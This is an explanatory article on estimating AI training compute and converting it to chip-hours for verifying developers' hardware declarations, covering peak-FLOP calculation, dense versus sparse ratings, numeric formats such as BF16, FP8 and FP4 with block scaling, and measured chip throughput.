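# Numeric precision formats and peak-FLOP counting for AI chips: from training compute to chip-hours

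## How a training total becomes a number of chips

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. Regulators use it as a rough proxy for how capable a model will be, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes "high-impact capabilities" in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre).

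An inspector who has a rough estimate of a model's training compute can check whether the chips a developer declared could have done the work in the time available. The check takes little more than dividing the training compute by the speed of a chip. But the same chip has several advertised speeds, and for the chip in the example below, the choice of speed alone changes the answer by a factor of four.

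A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers held in a format much like scientific notation. FLOP is a total and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is a rate, so the two are related like distance and speed. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the total is relevant to whether a training run crossed a threshold, while the rate is relevant to how much capacity someone has at a given moment. Chip rates are usually given in TFLOP/s (10^12 per second) or PFLOP/s (10^15 per second).

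Chips commonly carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Some software profilers count the pair as one operation, but chip makers usually count it as two, so Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also counts it as two. An inspector who took the model's total from a profiler that counts one and the chip's speed from a datasheet that counts two would be off by a factor of two.

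An accelerator is a chip that performs huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Most of the work in training a language model is matrix multiplication, in which one grid of numbers multiplies another and each entry of the result is a sum of many products. The usual reference point is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's architecture white paper for the H100 describes the chip's tensor cores as units that specialise in multiplying matrices and adding up the products.

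### Six operations per parameter per token

A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these two counts an outsider can get a good estimate of training compute with a rule that goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C = 6 × N × D

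Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each weight multiplies one input and the product is added to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations for the whole model. The backward pass computes how to change the weights to improve the prediction, which takes two matrix multiplications per layer. One gives the gradient for the weights, which is the direction in which to adjust them. The other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs to compute its own gradients. Each takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N, and the total is 6N per token. *CWM* (2025), a paper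 on an open-weights model for writing code, gives the same derivation. Updating the weights adds very little per token, since developers usually run many tokens through the model before each update.

The rule leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. These comparisons multiply tokens with each other, not with weights, so a count based on parameters misses them. *CWM* counts them as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the sequence length in tokens, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. With the layer proportions that Kaplan and colleagues treat as standard, N is about 12 × L × d², so the ratio of the attention term to 6N is about S / (12d). For a model 16,000 wide, attention adds about 4% with sequences of 8,000 tokens and nearly 70% with sequences of 131,000.

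Developers have so far done most of their training on shorter sequences. Erben and colleagues check the simple rule against Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and used sequences of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training. The simple rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. This error is small compared with those introduced in later steps, but it would grow if developers did most of their training on very long sequences.

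The word "active" matters more because each token in a mixture-of-experts model passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model uses only some of its parameters for that token. A model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 100 billion. An inspector who used the trillion figure would overstate the compute, and therefore the number of chips, tenfold.

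For example, training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or just under 10^26 FLOP.

### From operations to chip-hours

The second way to calculate training compute starts from the hardware. Erben and colleagues write it as number of chips × peak speed × duration × utilisation, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies use the same formula to report how much compute each customer has used. Peak speed is the chip's rated maximum. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the run achieves, which is always well below 100% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a cruder measure, the theoretical compute budget, which multiplies the hardware's assumed throughput by the time in use to give the amount of computation a customer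 could have done.

For example, OpenAI stated that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an older NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, multiplies the 2,500 V100-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s and a utilisation of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 16-bit format and the 30% utilisation are assumptions, because OpenAI stated neither.

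An inspector who already has C can turn the formula round:

chip-hours = C / (peak × utilisation × 3600)

The 3600 converts seconds to hours. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Dividing the chip-hours by the run's length in hours gives the number of chips.

The H100's peak depends on the number format. BF16 uses 16 bits for each value and FP8 uses 8, and the chip multiplies FP8 values twice as fast. For the version used in large servers, NVIDIA's specification table lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8. Both are sparse peaks, which means they include multiplications the chip skips because of a required pattern of zeros. The white paper gives both sparse and dense peaks, and the sparse peak is exactly double the dense one, which counts only the multiplications the chip carries out. The dense BF16 peak is therefore about 989 TFLOP/s.

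In BF16 at 40% utilisation, each chip delivers 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), the developer needs about 32,500 chips.

Someone who reads the largest number off the specification table and keeps the same 40% gets about 8,100.

| H100 peak used (at 40% utilisation) | TFLOP/s | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 90 days |
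|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 989 | 70 million | 32,500 |
| BF16, sparse | 1,979 | 35 million | 16,200 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 35 million | 16,200 |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 17.5 million | 8,100 |

The two middle rows are identical, so an unlabelled "1,979" in a spreadsheet could mean either of two quite different things. The last row is close to impossible for ordinary training, because 40% of 3,958 is 1,583 TFLOP/s, which is 160% of the chip's dense BF16 peak and 80% of its dense FP8 peak. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, so 40% is a reasonable figure only when it is applied to the peak it was measured against.

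The number of chips also depends on how long the run is assumed to last, though this assumption is easier to see. 70 million chip-hours mean 48,800 chips over 60 days or 24,400 over 120, and Erben and colleagues estimate that most current frontier runs last two to four months. Chip-hours are therefore a steadier basis for comparison than chip counts, at least where the developer's records show how long the run lasted.

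### Comparing the answer with the declared chips

Counting the hardware is the easier half of the check. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors visit data centres, match each chip's unique identifier against the declaration, and count the chips. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. The other half is estimating the training compute, C, from something other than the declared hardware, because otherwise the comparison is circular. The model's parameter count and number of training tokens are enough for this. Where a developer keeps those secret, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests, with a wider margin of error.

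If a developer has declared more chips than the model needed, that shows very little, because developers also use chips for experiments, abandoned runs and serving customers. Declaring fewer than the model needed suggests either that the developer has undeclared chips or that the inspector's arithmetic is wrong.

Which of those explanations looks right depends on the speed used in the formula. Suppose a developer declares that it used 20,000 H100s for 90 days, and an inspector estimates that training took 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of the dense BF16 peak, training would have needed 32,500 chips, so 12,500 seem to be missing. But if the developer trained in FP8 and sustained 40% of the dense FP8 peak, about 16,200 chips were enough and the declaration was honest. In that case, the inspector raised a false alarm by assuming too low a rate.

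The opposite mistake, dividing by too high a rate, can hide undeclared chips. Suppose another developer trains in BF16 on 32,500 H100s but declares only 10,000. An inspector who divides the training total by the H100's headline sparse FP8 rate finds that 8,100 chips would have been enough and passes the declaration, missing 22,500 chips.

These directions hold for this check only, and the literature on verification often describes a different one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the chips and ask whether declared work explains all the hours they were active. They use nearly the same formula, dividing the declared operations by peak times utilisation to get the chip-hours accounted for, and they tell the verifier to set both the peak and the utilisation high. In their setting that is the cautious choice, because a developer who ran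 faster than the verifier assumed would have hours left over for secret work. But it can leave honest, slower developers unable to account for all their hours. If a developer spent 70 million chip-hours on a BF16 run and the verifier assumed the sparse FP8 rate, the developer could account for only 17.5 million of them. Baker and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that the verifier assume the best utilisation achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and help developers reach it.

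A high rate therefore causes false alarms when checking whether the work accounts for all the chips, and hides violations when checking whether the chips were enough for the work, so which rate is "conservative" depends on the check. When models in different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format, since this may overstate total compute and regulators would rather catch too many large models than too few. In a check on declared chips, however, the peak is in the denominator, so the same choice understates the hardware a model needed.

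Any error in C causes a proportional error in the number of chips. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from parameters and estimates from hardware can differ by up to a factor of two without any dishonesty, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. If someone also uses the wrong line of a datasheet and adds a factor of four, the total gap is eightfold, which is close to that threshold. A much tighter test seems possible, but only if the inspector and developer agree on the rate first.

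Number format changes the H100's rate by a factor of two, and the choice between dense and sparse peaks changes it by another factor of two. Utilisation can change it by a factor of three across the 20% to 60% range. Together, these factors put the number of chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days anywhere from 5,400 to 65,000, ignoring which combinations are realistic.

A developer that owns more than one kind of chip must also choose a unit of comparison. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a dense BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s, so the run that needs 32,500 H100s would need about 103,000 A100s at the same utilisation. On that basis, one H100 equals a little over three A100s. However, the A100 has no FP8 mode, and NVIDIA's own comparison of the H100 in FP8 with the A100 in 16-bit puts the ratio at 6.4. A developer with both chips could declare the same machines using either ratio.

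## How BF16, FP8 and FP4 store numbers

A chip can usually multiply numbers faster when they have fewer bits, as the H100 does in FP8. Newer chips also support FP4. But fewer bits mean fewer distinct values. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible bit patterns, an 8-bit format has 256, and a 4-bit format has 16. Developers can therefore use the small formats only where training still works with less precise numbers, which limits how much of a run can go at the faster rate.

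### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent that sets its rough size as a power of two, and a mantissa that holds its remaining digits. Engineers write the split as ExMy, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus the sign. For most bit patterns the value is:

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

S, E and M are the three fields read as whole numbers, m is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a fixed offset that allows negative exponents. When E is zero, the 1 in the bracket becomes 0 and the power of two becomes 2^(1 − bias), which lets the format represent zero and a few very small values. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule for the 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit formats. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm drew up this industry standard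 together.

BF16 stores π with an exponent field of 128 and a mantissa field of 73. The exponent bias is 127 and the mantissa has seven bits, so the stored value is 2 × (1 + 73/128), or 3.140625. The nearest value to π is 3.25 in E4M3 and 3 in FP4.

A format with more exponent bits can hold a wider range of sizes, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring values. The gaps double at each power of two, so BF16 values are 0.0078 apart just above 1 and 2 apart just above 256.

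| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off. Google developed it for its own AI chips. It keeps almost the whole range of FP32 at half the size. FP16 has smaller gaps between numbers but a much narrower range, so developers who train in it often have to scale up their gradients to keep the small ones from rounding to zero.

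FP8 comes in two variants because no single split of eight bits suits every part of training. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022), a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) and E5M2 for gradients. E5M2 has coarser steps than E4M3 but a much wider range. The proposal also drops infinities from E4M3 and uses the freed bit patterns for ordinary numbers, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448.

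E2M1, the usual 4-bit format, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Zero takes up two of the sixteen bit patterns, which leaves fifteen distinct values. The format has no values between 4 and 6, and any number with a magnitude below 0.25 rounds to zero.

### Scale factors

Many of the numbers in a model are far smaller than 0.25, so converting them directly to FP4 would round them to zero. Software therefore first divides the numbers by a scale factor that brings the largest one near the top of the format's range, then multiplies by the same factor after the arithmetic. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares FP4 to a tiny ruler with a handful of marks, and the scale factor to choosing where to lay it.

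The simplest scheme gives each tensor (a grid of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) its own scale factor, which is often enough for FP8. Micikevicius and colleagues tested what happens without these scale factors. They took a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained in BF16, and converted its numbers to E4M3 using the same fixed offset everywhere. When they converted only the inputs to matrix multiplications, several offsets matched the BF16 model. When they also converted the residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, no single offset was good enough. One offset gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.59, compared with 10.19 for the original model.

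FP4 has so little range that even one scale per tensor is usually too coarse. The MX (microscaling) formats split each tensor into blocks of 32 values and give every block its own 8-bit scale. The scale's format, E8M0, has an exponent but no sign or mantissa, so the scale can only be a power of two, from 2^−127 to 2^127. MXFP8 and MXFP4 store FP8 and FP4 values this way.

NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses the same fifteen values in blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in E4M3. These scales can fall between powers of two, but they only range from about 0.002 to 448, so NVFP4 adds a second scale in FP32 for the whole tensor. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), software first multiplies the tensor by 2,688 divided by the tensor's largest magnitude, where 2,688 (6 × 448) is the largest magnitude that a 4-bit value and its block scale can represent together. It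 then picks a scale for each block that brings the block's largest magnitude to about 6.

The names are not quite settled. *MXCode* (Kolhe, Demirkiran and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on compressing weights, uses "MXFP4" for a group of formats that includes NVFP4 and a newer variant with blocks of 16 and a wider-ranging scale. Of these, only the version with blocks of 32 is in the MX standard, last revised in October 2026. This ambiguity matters little when checking chip counts, at least on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, because they run MXFP4 and NVFP4 at the same rated speed.

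The scales take up some memory of their own. If each value has d bits and each block of k values shares a scale of w bits, then:

bits per value = d + w / k

That gives 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value for MXFP4, 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 for NVFP4 and 8.25 for MXFP8. NVFP4's tensor-wide scale adds 32 bits per tensor, which is negligible when the tensor has millions of values. NVFP4 therefore takes about 3.5 times less memory than a 16-bit format, rather than four times less, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*.

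### What one outlier does to its neighbours

Suppose a tensor has just eight values, seven of them small and one very large, and that the blocks have four values each. (Real blocks have 16 or 32, but the arithmetic is the same.)

With one scale for the whole tensor, the outlier of 12 has to map to 6, so the scale is 2. Dividing 0.45 by 2 gives 0.225, which rounds to 0. Dividing 0.60 by 2 gives 0.3, which rounds to 0.5 and becomes 1 when multiplied by the scale. With a scale per block, the outlier no longer affects the first block's scale. The largest value in that block is 0.60, so its ideal scale is 0.1, but a format limited to powers of two has to use 0.125.

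The table shows the value that comes back after conversion to FP4, with the error in brackets.

| Original | One scale for the tensor (2) | Block scale, power of two | Block scale, any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First block** | | scale 0.125 | scale 0.1 |
| 0.11 | 0 (0.11) | 0.125 (0.015) | 0.1 (0.01) |
| −0.27 | 0 (0.27) | −0.25 (0.02) | −0.3 (0.03) |
| 0.45 | 0 (0.45) | 0.5 (0.05) | 0.4 (0.05) |
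| 0.60 | 1 (0.40) | 0.5 (0.10) | 0.6 (0) |
| **Second block** | | scale 2 | scale 2 |
| 0.33 | 0 (0.33) | 0 (0.33) | 0 (0.33) |
| −0.40 | 0 (0.40) | 0 (0.40) | 0 (0.40) |
| 0.20 | 0 (0.20) | 0 (0.20) | 0 (0.20) |
| 12 | 12 (0) | 12 (0) | 12 (0) |

In the first block, the total error falls from 1.23 with a tensor-wide scale to 0.185 with a power-of-two block scale and 0.09 with an exact one. NVFP4's 8-bit scale format would round the exact scale of 0.1 to about 0.098, for a total error of 0.10. The second block gains nothing, because its three small values still share a scale with the outlier. Smaller blocks limit this problem, since an outlier can reduce the accuracy of up to 31 neighbours in MXFP4 but only 15 in NVFP4.

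FP8 represents the same tensor much more accurately. In E4M3 with a single scale of 12/448, none of the eight values rounds to zero, and the largest error is about 0.02.

Power-of-two scales have another drawback, which depends on whether the software rounds them up or down. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives the example of a block whose largest value is just over 3. The ideal scale is just over 0.5, and rounding it up to the next power of two gives 1. The largest value becomes 3, so the block never uses ±4 or ±6, which are four of FP4's fifteen values. The basic method in the MX standard can round the scale down instead, which avoids this waste but can cut off large values. For example, a block whose largest value is 7.9 gets a scale of 1, and the 7.9 becomes 6. NVIDIA usually rounds up, because cutting off large values has destabilised training in MXFP8.

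### Why fewer bits are faster

Part of the gain comes from smaller multipliers. A chip multiplies two mantissas much as a person does long multiplication, with one small product for each pair of digits. BF16 has eight significant bits, including a leading 1 that isn't stored because it is nearly always there, so a multiplication involves 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products. E4M3 has four significant bits and needs 16 products, and E2M1 has two and needs 4. On this rough count, each step down cuts the multiplier to a quarter of its size, so designers can fit more multipliers in the same area. The circuits that add the exponents, line up the products and keep a running sum shrink much less, so the overall gain is smaller than the multipliers alone would give.

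The rest comes from moving less data. Multipliers are idle until their inputs arrive from memory, and the same wires can carry twice as many 8-bit values per second as 16-bit ones. Smaller values also take less energy to move and multiply, as NVIDIA points out, and power is one limit on how fast a chip can run.

The arithmetic speeds up only if both inputs to the multiplication are in the small format. If a developer stores the weights in 4 bits but leaves the activations in 16, the chip has less to fetch from memory but still multiplies at the 16-bit rate. Huang and colleagues also note that converting activations to FP4 just before each multiplication takes time. If the chip does this as a separate step, the data make an extra trip through memory, which can reduce the speedup. Developers can avoid most of this overhead by merging the conversion into the multiplication.

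An inspector cannot tell how fast the chips ran from the format in which a developer stores a model alone. In their training experiments, Micikevicius and colleagues rounded values to FP8 but did the arithmetic in a 16-bit or wider format, because they were testing accuracy rather than speed. Such a run uses FP8 values but gets none of the FP8 speed-up. The storage and arithmetic formats also differ in the method of Kolhe and colleagues, who store weights at about 2 bits each and expand them to FP4 for the multiplication.

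### Why the sums stay in higher precision

The sums in a matrix multiplication often add thousands of products, and even a single product may not be a value the small format can store. For example, 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, which is not one of the fifteen values FP4 can store.

The sums would go wrong even if every product fit. Suppose a chip adds up 10,000 products that each equal 1 and keeps the running total in BF16. The total stops at 256, because the next BF16 value is 258 and 257 rounds down to 256. In E4M3 the total would stop at 16, and in E2M1 at 4. In FP32 it could keep increasing by 1 up to about 16.8 million.

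Chips therefore multiply in the small format and add in a larger one. Blackwell chips multiply the values within a block, apply the two block scales to the partial sum, and add the partial sums in higher precision to give an FP32 result. The MX standard also recommends an FP32 result, but Rouhani and colleagues leave the precision of the intermediate steps to the chip maker, so two chips running MXFP8 may give different answers. Half of the "FP8" operations on a datasheet are additions, which run at higher precision than 8 bits.

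Work outside the large matrix multiplications, such as updating the weights, usually also stays in BF16 or FP32. Developers call this combination of formats mixed precision.

### Doubling is a design choice

Halving the bits doubles the speed in the H100's figures, but not always on later chips. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists rated speed-ups over BF16 for two Blackwell products, the GB200 and the later GB300. Both run 8-bit MX formats and 6-bit formats at twice the BF16 rate, so going from 8 bits to 6 saves memory but no arithmetic time. In FP4, the GB200 is four times as fast as in BF16, and the GB300 is six times as fast.

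The FP4 values are the same on both chips, so the difference comes from how NVIDIA divided up the hardware. NVIDIA also lists a dense NVFP4 peak three times the dense FP8 peak for Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. A chip with no circuits for a format, such as the A100 with FP8, gains no arithmetic speed from it.

An inspector therefore cannot work out a chip's other peaks from its BF16 peak and the number of bits alone. Assuming that the rate doubles each time the bits halve would put a GB300's FP4 peak at four times its BF16 peak, but it is actually six times. For a run entirely in FP4, an inspector who made this assumption would overestimate the number of chips the developer needed by 50%, given the same utilisation.

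## How vendors arrive at a peak figure, with and without sparsity

A vendor calculates a chip's dense peak by multiplying three numbers:

peak = number of matrix units × FLOP per unit per clock cycle × clock speed

The clock is the pulse that paces a chip's circuits, and at 1 GHz it ticks a billion times a second. On the H100 the matrix units are the tensor cores. NVIDIA (2022) lists 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the chip's basic processing blocks, for the version used in large servers. Each SM has four tensor cores, which makes 528. In BF16 a tensor core can do 512 multiplications and 512 additions per cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 GHz, so:

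528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 = 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

In FP8 each tensor core does 2,048 operations per cycle, which gives 1,979 TFLOP/s.

The same calculation explains why the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in BF16. The A100 has 108 SMs, its tensor cores do half as much per cycle, and its clock runs at 1.41 GHz, for a peak of 312 TFLOP/s. The H100's extra SMs account for a factor of 1.22, its better tensor cores for 2, and its faster clock for 1.3.

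An inspector can also run the formula backwards to check another maker's figure. AMD rates its MI455X accelerator at 20.13 PFLOP/s in FP8, with 256 processing blocks and a top clock of 2.4 GHz. Dividing the peak rate by the number of blocks and the clock speed gives about 32,768 (2^15) FLOP per block per cycle. Designers usually build these circuits in powers of two, so the result suggests that AMD used the same formula.

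The name "H100" covers several products. The full design has 144 SMs, of which NVIDIA enables 132 in the server version and 114 in a plug-in card. A third product, the H100 NVL, has a dense BF16 peak of about 835 TFLOP/s, 16% below the server version. If a declaration lists only "H100", a peak figure based on it could be wrong by that much.

### Which clock speed goes into the formula

The number of tensor cores is fixed, but the clock speed varies from moment to moment. Vendors calculate peak figures using the boost clock, a high speed that the chip reaches when power and temperature allow. The boost clock can differ between figures for the same chip. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 TFLOP/s for ordinary FP32 arithmetic outside the tensor cores, which implies a clock of 1.98 GHz. At that speed, the BF16 formula would give 1,070 TFLOP/s instead of the published 989.

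The choice of clock speed affects the theoretical peaks listed in supercomputer rankings, because submitters decide how to calculate them. NVIDIA used to base its A100 entries on 1,305 MHz, the speed the chip could hold at its power limit during the ranking's benchmark, while the manufacturer HPE used the chip's guaranteed base clock of 1,095 MHz. For BF16, the same A100 would have a peak of 289 TFLOP/s at 1,305 MHz, 242 TFLOP/s at 1,095 MHz and 312 TFLOP/s at its boost clock of 1,410 MHz. A lower peak also makes a machine look more efficient, because its measured speed is then a larger share of the peak.

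Profiling software can introduce the same discrepancy. In *Discrepancy in Tensor Core FP16 Performance Ceiling on H100 SXM*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user expected a 16-bit ceiling of about 900 TFLOP/s but got about 700 from NVIDIA's profiler. A reply explained that the profiler uses the measured clock speed, in this case 1.39 GHz, while NVIDIA's white paper uses the boost clock. At 1.39 GHz the formula gives 752 TFLOP/s. A program running at 70% of that ceiling is at 53% of the datasheet peak. An inspector who receives a percentage from a developer therefore needs to know which peak the developer used.

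### How fast chips multiply in practice

The dense peak assumes that the chip always runs at its boost clock, that power never limits it, and that every tensor core has new inputs ready on every cycle. A real program comes closest to these conditions when it multiplies two very large matrices, because the chip can reuse each value many times after fetching it from memory. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports that chips rarely reach their listed peak and fall furthest short on small matrices.

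Power often limits a chip's speed even when the data arrive on time. In the same tests, an H100 multiplying FP8 matrices drew nearly its maximum of 700 watts at only moderate utilisation. A chip that reaches its power limit lowers its clock, so every tensor core does less work per second. Operators can also set the H100's limit below 700 watts, which slows the chip under load without changing its rated peak.

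Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, measured this effect on the B300, a Blackwell chip with a dense BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. They ran very large matrix multiplications of different shapes, and the power limit was active in 99.3% of their readings. Across these shapes, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and the median speed fell from 1,366 to 1,163 TFLOP/s, or from 61% to 52% of the rated peak.

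The slower clock explains most of the shortfall. The chip delivered 1.16 to 1.19 TFLOP/s per MHz for each shape, so it would need a clock of about 1,900 MHz to reach its rated peak. The rating is based on roughly that speed, since the closely related B200 runs at clock speeds similar to the H100's, according to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*. The tensor cores were therefore busy nearly all the time, but at little more than half the advertised clock.

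Measured throughput also depends on the values in the matrices. Tao and colleagues timed a BF16 multiplication of about 35 trillion operations on a B300. With random weights it took 24.7 milliseconds, or 1,423 TFLOP/s, which is 63% of peak. With every weight set to zero, a multiplication of the same size and format took 19.4 milliseconds, or 1,811 TFLOP/s. A likely reason is that circuits use less power when fewer bits change between 0 and 1, which lets a power-limited chip keep a higher clock speed. Tao and colleagues did not record power or clock speed during this test, so they leave the cause open.

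A user in another forum thread, *H100 PCIe hgemm cannot reach peak performance*, saw something similar on the PCIe version of the H100. The card stayed below 60% of its theoretical peak with ordinary inputs, but held 1.75 GHz and passed 700 TFLOP/s with matrices of zeros. Inspectors should test chips with realistic values, because a benchmark on zeros can make a chip look much faster than it would be in training.

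*Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's technical blog, distinguishes peak FLOPs, the theoretical figure, from max-achievable FLOPs, the highest sustained speed across a range of matrix sizes. In October 2026, Masters introduced a third measure, typical attained FLOPs, which averages over a set of multiplications that the tester chooses in advance, so nobody can pick the best result afterwards.

The gap between rated and achievable speed also differs between makers. In *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) spent five months testing AMD's MI300X against two NVIDIA chips. On paper, the AMD chip had a large advantage, but they found that its specifications did not represent its real-world performance. If an inspector applies the same percentage of peak to both makers' chips, the estimate will overstate one maker's speed relative to the other's.

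Measured speeds give an inspector a stricter lower limit on the number of chips than rated peaks do. Training can't run faster on average than the chip's best matrix multiplication, because it also involves communication and slower kinds of arithmetic. At the B300's rated BF16 peak, 10^26 FLOP would take 12.3 million chip-hours, or 5,700 chips for 90 days. At the measured 1,423 TFLOP/s, it would take 19.5 million chip-hours, or about 9,000 chips for 90 days. A developer who declared 7,000 B300s for such a run would therefore have enough chips according to the rated peak, but too few according to the measured speed. The measured limit is not exact, because some other matrix shape might run a little faster than the one Tao and colleagues timed, but it is much closer to what the hardware can do.

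### How 2:4 sparsity doubles the figure

NVIDIA's sparse peaks rely on a pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so the chip can skip those multiplications.

Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7. The software sets the two closest to zero to exactly zero, which leaves 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. It then stores only 0.9 and −0.7, each with a two-bit label for its position in the group. In BF16, the group shrinks from 64 bits to 36.

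Suppose the model multiplies these weights by the activations 2, 3, 4 and 1 and adds up the results. The tensor core uses the labels to pick out the first and fourth activations, and computes 0.9 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1. All four original weights would have given 1.0, so the shortcut introduces an error of 0.1. The chip has done two multiplications and two additions, or four FLOP, but NVIDIA counts eight, as if the chip had also processed the two zeros. The group takes half as long as four ordinary weights would, so the advertised rate doubles even though the tensor cores do no more operations per second.

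The chip can skip zeros only if they fit the pattern. It multiplies by zeros in irregular places as it would by any other number. Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can use the pattern.

NVIDIA's H100 datasheet marks its tensor core figures with an asterisk, explained in an easily missed footnote: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." A reader looking for the dense BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s will find that number in the table, but it is the sparse peak for TF32, which runs at half the BF16 rate.

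Real programs run less than twice as fast with sparsity. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, a paper from Meta (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026), reports measured speed-ups of about 1.4 to 1.5 times for individual matrix multiplications with 2:4 sparsity. A whole training run gains even less, because much of its work stays dense. The paper estimates that applying 2:4 sparsity to all the feed-forward layers, which do much of the arithmetic in a language model, would make training about 1.2 times as fast for a model with 405 billion parameters. On that estimate, the BF16 run that needs 32,500 H100s without sparsity would need about 27,100 with it, rather than the 16,200 implied by the sparse peak.

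### 2:4 sparsity in pretraining

Developers have mostly used this kind of sparsity to speed up trained models, removing some weights and then adjusting the rest to recover accuracy. Pretraining, the long first stage that uses most of the compute, is harder to speed up this way because the weights keep changing and the software must keep choosing which ones to drop. A tiny change can switch a weight from zero to its full value, which makes the model's error jump. The backward pass also uses the transpose of each weight matrix, and a matrix that fits the 2:4 pattern along its rows may not fit it along its columns.

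*Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (2024) identifies low accuracy as one of the two main obstacles to sparse training and proposes finishing with a stage of ordinary dense training. In its experiments, the dense stage worked better at the end than at the beginning, and the resulting models were about as accurate as densely trained ones.

Madhyastha and colleagues smooth out the jumps with soft thresholding. In each group of four, they subtract the second-smallest magnitude from every weight's magnitude and set anything below zero to zero. The weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7 become 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6. Weights therefore enter or leave the pattern gradually, but sparse training still gave a higher training loss (a measure of prediction error) than dense training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.758 with dense training, 2.784 when one of the two feed-forward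 weight matrices was sparse throughout training, and 2.844 when both were.

Their best recipe for that model used 30,000 sparse steps followed by 30,000 dense ones, and matched the dense model's average score of 0.527 on standard tests. With 50,000 sparse steps, the score fell to 0.514. The recipe also used a second method that exploits zeros in the activations. Their estimated total speed-up of about 1.35 times is based on tests of individual multiplications.

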